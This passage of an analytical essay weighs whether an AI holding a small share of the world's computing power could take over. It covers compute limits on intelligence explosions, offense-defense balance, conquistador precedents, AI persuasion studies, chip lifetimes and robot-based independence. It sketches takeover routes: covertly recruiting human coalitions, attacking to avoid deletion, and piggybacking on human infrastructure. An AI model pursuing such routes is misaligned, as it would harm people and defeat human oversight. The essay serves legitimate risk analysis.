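| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

These speeds are for a single moment, before ideas get harder to find. A company near its ceiling could not make up for harder problems by adding more AI researchers, so its progress would eventually slow.

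Epoch AI has used this kind of model to argue that a software intelligence explosion could stall early. It cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4 for workers and machines. If AI research were similar, no amount of AI labour could make it six times faster.

In a 2025 article for Forethought, Davidson argues that estimates from factories are weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of having workers who are smarter or think faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in their field were as good as the best employee instead of the typical one. Their median answer was six times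 faster.

An AI company also has ways to save computing power that a washing-machine factory doesn't. Its researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones sooner. If one way of improving AI needs too many chips, they can switch to another. Davidson expects AIs to work out how to reorganise research around abundant labour in days or weeks, although human industries have taken years to make similar changes.

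Davidson's most direct reply is that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs. When a new method halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can train twice as many such models on the same chips. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better software doesn't increase the number of those researchers can run. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size. Yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down.

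That is a good argument against a very tight limit, but it doesn't rule out a looser one. AI companies were also hiring rapidly during those years, and the extra researchers may have made up for the shortage of large experiments. Progress might have been faster with more researchers and more large experiments.

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from the history of the field. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past innovations, with some small tests, by a University of Chicago team. The team found that researchers had needed a lot of computing power to develop and check the largest advances, and could not have simply scaled them up from small versions. This fits the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, because a small experiment would have made the transformer look much less important than it was.

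Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, because he finds it implausible that the speed-up has a ceiling below tenfold and somewhat implausible that it has one below thirtyfold. He bases this on conversations with researchers and on the savings they could make. Within that range, he expects shortages of computing power to have little effect until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, progress with a thousand times the labour is already three times slower at ρ = −0.2 than at ρ = 0, though even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous.

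After accounting for limits on computing power, he puts the chance of a very large explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in less than a year with no new hardware.

Time may also be a limit, because large training runs can last three months or more, and even millions of researchers cannot learn a run's result before it finishes. Chan and colleagues note that developers could shorten the wait by training models more efficiently or by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but nobody knows by how much.

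### Evidence from AI companies

Researchers can use AI companies' spending to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because some of the companies were founded late in that period, they had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared the price of computing power with researchers' wages, and looked at how much computing power each company used per employee.

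A company that can easily use one input instead of another will respond strongly to a change in their relative prices. Whitfill and Wu express the strength of this response as the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). Fixed hardware limits what unlimited AI labour can achieve if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1. At zero, extra AI labour achieves nothing without extra computing power.

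Their two versions of the calculation give opposite answers. When they count computing power in operations, σ is 2.58, so researchers and chips can easily replace each other. When they count it in experiments near the size of the largest models, σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The versions disagree because the price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, while the cost of a large experiment rose. As operations got cheaper, companies used far more of them per researcher, as one would expect if computing power could replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that experiments near their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power, which suggests that they can't do without it.

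Neither version is clearly right. The version based on operations has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of the largest training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and doing so changed it completely. The version based on experiments depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu took a figure for OpenAI in 2024, one unit of computing power for research for every three for training, and applied it to every company in every year. They admit that the result could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much over time.

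Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The two figures may define training differently, but such a large gap shows how little outsiders know about the way the company divides its computing power.

The more optimistic result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they used another method, σ in the version based on operations fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, which would be around 300-fold with equal weights. The margin of error includes 1, so this check cannot show whether there is a ceiling.

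Work published in 2026 has not settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. They say the limited data point against a software intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that way. Companies could provide much better evidence by publishing how they divide their computing power between experiments, training and AI researchers, and how that division has changed.

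### The argument between Ó hÉigeartaigh and Soares

In May 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that limits on computing power would slow takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replied that this would be true only if AI kept needing the same amount of computing power.

Soares is right that the computing power needed for a given ability doesn't stay constant. Every estimate of software progress shows it falling, though the estimates differ on how fast. But developers have used the efficiency gains to do larger training runs, so someone trying to go beyond the best existing AI may still run short of chips, even though last year's abilities now take much less computing power.

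The length of the takeoff also matters. If software progress cuts the hardware requirement threefold a year, the requirement falls by only a quarter in three months. At tenfold a year, it falls by a little under half. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore strong for a takeoff that lasts weeks or months, unless software starts to improve much faster than it has so far. If an intelligence explosion compressed ten years of progress at the threefold rate into one, the requirement would fall about 16-fold in three months. Over several years, ordinary progress is enough to support Soares's point.

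So they disagree mainly about the value of r and the need for large experiments. The human brain shows that very efficient minds are possible, but it doesn't show how many experiments researchers would need to find a program for one.

### Whether a leader could keep its advantage

How much software progress helps an attacker also depends on who gets it. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) assumes that better methods benefit every developer, but notes that a leading company might keep its data and inventions secret, or tailor them so closely to its own models and hardware that others could make little use of them. Smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, though they would still benefit from any methods the rest of the field shared.

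There is some evidence that developers differ widely in how much computing power they need to reach the same ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that some need up to 61 times as much as others, though this compares the extremes. A two-month lead gives only a 1.2-fold advantage at today's pace.

If an intelligence explosion made software improve ten times as fast as it does now, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's rate of threefold a year. The leader would then get six times as much out of each chip as its rivals, and could match the rest of the world with 14 percent of the world's computing power, rather than the 45 percent it would need at today's rate. OpenAI probably has about 14 percent already.

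An AI with 1 percent of the world's computing power would need a 99-fold advantage in software, which would take more than four years to develop at today's pace of progress but only about five months at ten times that pace. Rivals could prevent the leader from gaining this advantage by stealing or rediscovering its methods within those months, or by speeding up their own progress just as much soon after the leader does. A shortage of chips for experiments could also keep progress well below ten times today's pace, which would give rivals longer to catch up.

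## Whether an AI with a small share could still prevail

An AI with 1 percent of the world's computing power would need a 99-fold software advantage to match everyone else, but it might be able to win without matching them. Barak thinks the outcome depends on relative capability, meaning how able an AI is compared with everyone who opposes it. Byrnes thinks that for some acts only absolute capability matters, so an AI able to carry them out could do so however much hardware its opponents own.

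### Fixed levels of ability and idle defenders

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes considers the relative view as an objection to his own hardware estimate. If one gaming PC can run a human-level AI, a large data centre can run a far cleverer one, so the AIs of big, responsible organisations should always outclass those of careless individuals. He replies that the big organisations may not use their strength, because they fail to agree with each other or do not try, and that attack may be easier than defence. His example is research that makes germs more dangerous in order to study them. Many clever people and powerful institutions could work to ban it, but most are doing nothing, a few have tried and failed, and some make the problem worse.

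If defenders behave like this, their strength on paper doesn't protect anyone. Byrnes thinks one or a few AIs as good at science as von Neumann could probably plan and carry out some catastrophic acts.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust a well-behaved AI enough to let it defend them. He doubts that better computer security, international cooperation or more resilient societies would provide enough protection. That leaves extreme measures, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building an AI that could get out of control, or handing the defence to a friendly AI that people could no longer correct.

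Well-resourced defenders can raise the level of ability an attacker needs by fixing more security holes, detecting attacks sooner, and requiring more people to approve dangerous steps.

A small formula shows where the two sides part. Let T be the ability an attack requires, T₀ the ability it would require with no AI defence at all, D the defenders' resources, u the fraction of those resources they use for defence, and k the amount by which each unit of defence raises the requirement:

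T = T₀ + k × u × D

If u is zero, T stays at T₀ however large D becomes, which is what Byrnes fears. If u stays constant, T rises with D, as Barak expects. If the defenders' resources grow tenfold but the fraction they use falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, they are no safer than before. The value of k also differs between kinds of attack, so Barak could be right about computer break-ins and Byrnes about something harder to guard against.

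The number of attackers matters too, because by Byrnes's figures tens of thousands of people and groups could train a dangerous AI. If 10,000 dangerous AIs each made one independent attempt to take over, defences that stopped 99.99 percent of attempts would still leave a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts would not be independent, because a fix that stops one attacker often stops many others, and each failure warns the defenders.

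Failed AI attacks may well come early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why an AI weaker than its opponents might attack anyway. It might expect its developer to delete it and prefer a poor chance of success to none, it might overestimate its own strength, or it might want much less than control of the world. A few failed attacks could frighten governments and companies into spending more on defence. The example of dangerous germs is weak evidence about how they would react to such a scare, because most people have never had to think about that danger.

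Even if Byrnes is right about catastrophic acts, his argument doesn't show that an AI that starts with a small share of computing power could gain control and keep it. An attack could kill a great many people without giving the attacker control of anything, and an AI that depended on people for electricity would be harming its own suppliers.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's essay *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three historical cases in which a small force prevailed. He offers them as counterexamples to claims he had heard from several people, including Grace and Christiano. He summarised those claims as the view that nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and two years later the Aztec empire had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca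 emperor in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, set out to seize ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control its trade, and by 1513 he had largely done so.

Kokotajlo guesses that these victories depended on skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades. Steel armour and horses helped, but Kokotajlo doesn't think that weapons explain the victories, because armoured men could still be killed and gunpowder was scarce. He asks readers to imagine that Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did.

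He infers that an AI might need only a modest lead in technology and cunning, and that it would not have to fight humanity directly. One group of people with AI advisers might defeat another, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers, using the people who obeyed them to put down those who didn't. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading history books did not change his overall opinion.

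Historians describe a much larger winning side. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, shows that many thousands of native and black allies fought alongside the Spaniards and vastly outnumbered them. Native people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. The archaeologist David Carballo, writing for Oxford University Press (2021), calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a "blatant falsehood" because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought, guided and translated. An online commenter who defended the argument of Kokotajlo's essay put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent, which implies an army of about 25,000 if the other 2 percent were 500 Spaniards.

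Those allies had their own reasons to fight. The people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important partners, were old enemies of the Aztecs. Cortés arrived while their hatred was strong and offered them a chance to act on it.

Critics of the essay also argued that disease was the main reason for the conquests. Kokotajlo replied that it played no part in Afonso's success. He added that even if disease cut the Aztecs' and Incas' strength by 90 percent, the invaders would still have beaten the equivalent of an opponent 1,000 times their size, rather than 10,000 times. One critic answered that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses much more than 90 percent of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three histories.

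Kokotajlo's critics are more convincing on this point in the case of Peru. Pizarro arrived as the Incas were finishing a war between two brothers over the throne. The war had followed the death of their father, probably from a European disease. Ten years earlier, a force of the same size would have faced a united empire. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo himself expected to find that disease had mattered to Pizarro mainly by reducing the number of native soldiers and starting that war.

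The idea that the Spaniards won by cunning has less support. Restall says the Aztecs were accomplished diplomats who understood hard political bargaining, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet that reported on one of his talks. He blames their defeat on disease, local rivalries and Spanish steel.

Disease does not complicate Afonso's case, but the case shows less about gaining control. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans had no general military superiority in this period. They dominated the sea largely because the strong states of Asia cared little about fighting or trading there, and they deferred to those states on land. A scholarly review, *J. C. Sharman, Empires of the Weak*, reports his view that Europe gained no military edge over Asia until the Industrial Revolution and that opponents usually closed any gap quickly. Afonso therefore took something valuable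 that his strongest neighbours were not guarding. An AI might do the same in a neglected part of the economy, but it would still be far from ruling the world.

The East India Company is a closer precedent for growth from a small base. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal after persuading the enemy commander, Mir Jafar, to change sides. Eight years later the company had the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for further conquests. Japan, by contrast, avoided foreign rule. In the 1850s it faced Western powers with far better weapons, but it had time to study them, and it modernised its army and economy.

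Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit the argument. He began with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar conqueror from about the same time, and then came across Afonso, whom he had never heard of. That is a fair defense of how he chose his conquerors, but it doesn't show how often small forces failed. Sharman's account also suggests that for three centuries most Europeans in Asia and Africa didn't attempt anything so ambitious against strong states.

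The precedents show that a conqueror can begin with less power than everyone else combined. But by the time of the decisive battles the Spaniards belonged to a large side, so the precedents don't show that a small side can beat a large one. If an AI with 1 percent of the world's computing power led a coalition 50 times its size, as Cortés did, the coalition would have half. Whether an AI could do this depends less on its hardware than on how divided people are and whether it can win some of them over.

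### What computing power adds to persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured one part of that ability in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, held a written conversation of two to ten turns with a model that tried to move them in a set direction, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

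Models with ten times as much training compute moved opinions by an extra 1.59 points. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers fine-tuned in the same way. Among models that companies fine-tuned by their own methods, it was only 0.32 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain from size alone.

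The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen replies would change someone's mind most, and sent only that reply. This made a small free model, with 8 billion parameters, more persuasive, raising its effect from about 6 points to 9. It then did at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which used about 50 times as much computing power in training. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more false claims.

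A large share of the world's chips gives little advantage in this kind of influence, because someone with a good method and a model that fits on a laptop can come close to matching a leading company.

Many of the same researchers next tested AI against skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 top debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

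| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so it isn't quite comparable to the other rows. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments clearly beat the AI. The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked to the fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

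The AI's lead on political issues seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones did.

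Writing that much text takes very little hardware. The AI writes six or seven replies of 294 words each in a conversation, or about 2,600 tokens. If each token takes as many operations as Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5, one H100 would need between one and 30 seconds to write the AI's side. One percent of the world's chips in late 2026, about 500,000 H100e, could write the AI's side of a conversation with every adult on Earth in under five days.

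### Getting people to listen

The AI would still need those adults to take part and to stay persuaded. In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on participants' political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

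An AI that could talk to people every day might keep renewing its influence over them without their noticing. Kalla and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them its aim was to persuade. Another group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

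Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open conversation had about 11 times the effect. Kalla and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. They tested only one policy and one way of hiding the attempt. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might be more persuasive, though users might also notice what it was doing.

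Experience from politics supports the same conclusion. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one American firm sent over 3 million text messages to voters, which led to about 35,000 conversations with its AI, a little over 1 percent of the messages sent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which 1.7 percent of voters replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more. He also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterm elections, but Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points. This last comparison is weak evidence, since many other things affect elections and adverts are not conversations.

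Foreign influence campaigns had similar trouble. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three networks of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from within their own circles, though one expert warned that successful operations might not have been discovered yet. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. By one estimate he cites, an AI chatbot can win over a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but hardly a new kind of power.

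### From changed opinions to control

None of these experiments measures the ability to take over. The researchers chose the goals, and participants risked nothing by agreeing. Even the money they donated came from a £1 bonus. Shifting someone's view of a tax policy by ten points is very different from persuading an engineer to hand over a password or a general to disobey the government.

Averages can also understate how much persuasion could help an AI. A response rate of 1 percent is disappointing for a political party that needs millions of votes, but an AI that needed a few hundred helpers might find them among 35,000 conversations, particularly if it could pay them or offer something they already wanted. Cortés's allies joined him because they had a common enemy, and no persuasion experiment has tested that kind of offer.

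The experiments also leave out defenders, since participants usually heard only one side and had no AI of their own to check the claims. Defence may take little effort here. In the studies behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants saw a general warning before a model tried to change their minds, and as the title indicates, it gave them some protection. But someone has to deliver the warning, so Byrnes's doubt about whether defenders will act applies here too.

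When both sides have the same AI, its supplier may gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for. An AI that secretly influenced how a popular model answered would be able to do the same with very little computing power of its own.

### Observations that would favour each side

The most direct test would be to have one AI with a fixed amount of computing power attack sealed copies of real organisations' computer systems every year, as those organisations acquired more AI. If the attacks succeeded less often over time, that would support Barak's view. If they succeeded just as often against defenders with ten times the resources, that would suggest Byrnes is right, at least about computer security.

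It would also help to know how quickly organisations fix the security weaknesses their own AIs find. A long list of known but unfixed weaknesses would mean that defenders have strength they aren't using. If even small companies and public utilities made repairs within days, that would suggest defenders are using it.

To test this for persuasion, researchers could give each participant an AI adviser and vary the computing power behind both the adviser and the persuader. If the side with more computing power nearly always won, an AI's share of computing power would matter a great deal. The 2025 results suggest a smaller effect, since a hundredfold increase in training compute added only about 3 points, but nobody knows whether that holds when two AIs argue against each other.

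Testing Kokotajlo's argument requires evidence about whether people would stay loyal to an AI. If an AI with little hardware recruited people who kept working for it after they had learned what it was and the authorities had ordered them to stop, that would be a serious sign that a small share of computing power could grow into a large one. If its helpers usually left or reported it once they found out, it would have to keep deceiving its coalition, which gets harder as the coalition grows.

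## Whether an AI could do without human industry

An AI that won control with the help of human allies would still run on machines that people power, repair and replace. If it then killed those people, the machines would soon stop. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which she defines as a set of AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. She writes that AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy themselves too.

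Today's AIs are far from being able to do without human industry. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain the present AI population. She wants someone to work out the real number and track it as it falls.

The dependence argument is strong for an AI that wants to keep running and understands its own needs. Dependence wouldn't deter an AI that doesn't care whether it survives, or one that overestimates how long it could last without people. The argument also applies only to killing people or wrecking their industry, since an AI could rule people while still relying on their work.

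### How long the chips would last

Suppose chip production stops and 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year. After t years the share still working is 0.91^t, which falls to half in a little over seven years. The table applies this rate and two others to 50 million H100e, the middle of the range for late 2026.

| Chips that fail each year | Time until half are left | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years |
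|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 37 million | 27 million |
| 9% | 7 years | 19 million | 8 million |
| 30% | 2 years | 1.4 million | 40,000 |

The 9 percent figure, reported by the market research firm TrendForce, comes from 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty chips interrupted the training 148 times and faulty chip memory 72 times, which works out at 9 percent of the chips a year. But an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip, and some of these chips may have needed only a restart. According to Meta's own account, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), staff had to do significant manual work only three times in those 54 days, and software handled the rest.

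Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for each H100, or about 17.5 percent a year. Counting all 419 unplanned interruptions in Meta's run gives almost exactly the same rate, but Meta traced only about four-fifths of them to hardware.

Newer figures from Meta point to a yearly rate between 3 and 9 percent. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips. The chips and their memory caused 32 percent of these interruptions, which is a yearly rate of about 3 percent per chip with the usual eight chips to a server. Salpekar and colleagues also expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 chips. If the chips and their memory caused the same share of those failures, the rate would be about 9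 percent.

The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of its graphics chips, counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 chips in nearly seven years, or 3 to 4 percent a year. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a rate of 30 percent a year, based on an average chip life of 2.8 years that it derives from the Titan data. That average is hard to reconcile with the fact that nearly four fifths of the chips had no recorded failure. It may cover only the chips that failed.

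Cooling made a large difference to how long Titan's chips lasted. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke points out that cold air entered the cabinets from below, and that over 95 percent of the chips in the bottom cages survived for three years. In the best positions, over 90 percent survived for six years. An AI that could not replace its chips would have good reason to run them cool.

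Whole servers wear out faster because they have many other parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. If machines broke at that rate and nobody repaired them, half would be out of use within one to three years. Robots could extend that time by moving good parts between broken servers.

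All of these rates come from data centres with technicians, steady power and working cooling. Cooling faults caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list, because people keep the cooling running. Chips that lost their cooling would shut down within minutes. Without staff, most electricity grids would probably fail within days or weeks, since operators must constantly match supply to demand and many power plants need regular deliveries of fuel.

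A chip still works after losing power, however, so an AI that had its own electricity could use it later. To run day and night, a chip that draws 1,000 watts needs about a dozen solar panels (roughly 5 kilowatts) and a large battery. An AI that suddenly lost human support would therefore need to secure power within days, but it might have a decade or more to find a source of new chips.

### One server, one solar cell and one robot

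In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes the smallest base from which an AI might recover. He imagines an otherwise empty Earth after a catastrophe, with one AI server, a solar cell and a robot body that the AI operates remotely. The robot builds a crude second robot from salvaged car parts. Those two find parts for two more, the four become eight, and so on. If their number doubled every six months, there would be about a million robots after ten years.

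Byrnes points out that this plan would fail if the AI controlling each robot needed 10,000 high-end chips, because salvaging car parts would no longer be enough. Fifty million chips could control only 5,000 robots, so the doubling would stop after about six years even if every chip had power. Each robot's chips would draw 10 megawatts. At a 9 percent annual failure rate, each robot would also have to find or make 900 replacement chips a year, whereas a robot that needed only one chip would have to replace it about once every 11 years.

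One AI might operate several robots by writing a simple autopilot for routine movements and taking over only for hard decisions. Byrnes notes that this would only divide the number of chips needed by a constant. If one AI could manage 100 robots, each robot would still need 100 chips, and the world's stock of chips could control half a million robots.

Ten thousand chips per robot seems far too many. They would provide 10,000 times the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate for matching the human brain and 100,000 times Byrnes's own figure. If either estimate is roughly right, controlling the robots would not be the main obstacle.

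Making new chips would be much harder. Byrnes mentions the problem of improvising a chip industry from salvaged materials but leaves it for others to debate. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left only the machines and textbooks, humanity could need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs to do those specialists' jobs because it will be profitable, and that more intelligent AIs will be better at working out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

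Salvage would give an AI time to learn. If it lost 9 percent of its chips each year, 50 million would dwindle to 100,000 in about 66 years. With no customers to satisfy, the AI could also use methods too slow and wasteful for any company, such as drawing circuits one at a time with a beam of electrons. Byrnes's plan therefore looks possible for an AI that needs very little hardware, but only if its first robots can build working copies of themselves from scrap, which no existing robot has been shown to do.

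### Human labour and human consent

An AI would not have to start with scrap if human industry were still running. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument that an AI would depend on human industry. They say it could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better, for example by using existing robots to build more efficient robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology. They add that humans built an industrial civilisation after starting with nothing on the savannah, so a superintelligence that started with all of our factories should not find the task especially hard.

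This is a good answer to the claim that an AI must have its own industry before it can be dangerous, but it doesn't show how long the AI would have to rely on ours. People took many thousands of years to get from the savannah to the first computer, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no estimate of how much faster an AI would be. In the meantime, people could still cut off its power if they understood what it was doing and acted together.

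An AI could need people's labour without needing their consent. It needs their labour if somebody has to repair its power lines, but it needs their consent only if the repair workers can refuse and keep refusing under pressure. Occupying armies have often kept a country's power stations running with staff who wanted the occupiers gone. Workers may not know whom they are working for, may need the wages, or may be afraid. Cutting off the AI's electricity would also cut off their own homes and hospitals.

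Cotra accepts that AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical work. She thinks the number of people matters a great deal. AIs that need tens of millions of workers need the cooperation of much of society, but a small group of willing helpers or coerced workers might be enough if they need only hundreds or thousands.

### Independence through robots and factories

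The most discussed route to independence is for robots to take over the physical work of mining, construction, power supply and chip-making. This requires robots that can do nearly all of that work, enough robots to replace the human workers, and AIs that know how to run every stage. People would probably build most of the early robots for ordinary commercial reasons.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026), Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but they distrust that trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They then consider what would happen if robots became so useful at the end of 2027 that demand was almost unlimited.

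Building new factories would cause some of the delay. It takes six to nine months in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would be enough for at most 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière conclude that factories could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

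If sustaining AI takes 30 million full-time workers, as Cotra guesses, about 7 million robots working almost around the clock could supply the same hours. At 3 million a year, factories would need a little over two years to make that many. A shortage of robots might therefore delay independence by only about five years after robots became able to do the work. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that help build more robots, which could shorten the delay.

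Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast an economy could grow once machines did all the work. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If such an economy reinvests everything it makes, the only limit on its growth is how fast its equipment can produce more equipment. For an economy with a single product, the growth rate would be

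g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

Here a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k is the value of the equipment needed to produce one dollar of output a year. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the growth rate g is 0.5 a year, so output doubles every 1.4 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* does the calculation in detail, solving for all the industries together. It gives a doubling time of 1.2 years if factories run as much as they do now, or 2.1 years if robots and the computing power that replaces workers both cost ten times as much.

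The calculation assumes that controlling a robot that replaces one worker takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. If it instead took 10,000 high-end chips, the computing hardware for each $30,000 robot would cost over $500 million at the calculation's prices for servers and data centres. An economy that relied on such robots could not grow at close to these rates.

Growth would also start slowly, because the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects total output to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four years.

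An economy in which machines do 95 percent of the work would still stop if the people who do the other 5 percent died. Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would hardly matter, because if people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that an AI could do without people.

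Lee expects that last few percent to take a long time. He thinks companies will mostly buy specialised machines and pay people to carry parts, clear faults and make repairs, because this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Many of the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, in mines and crawl spaces and on telephone poles. He also doubts that today's robots have good enough hands or can work for years without expensive repairs.

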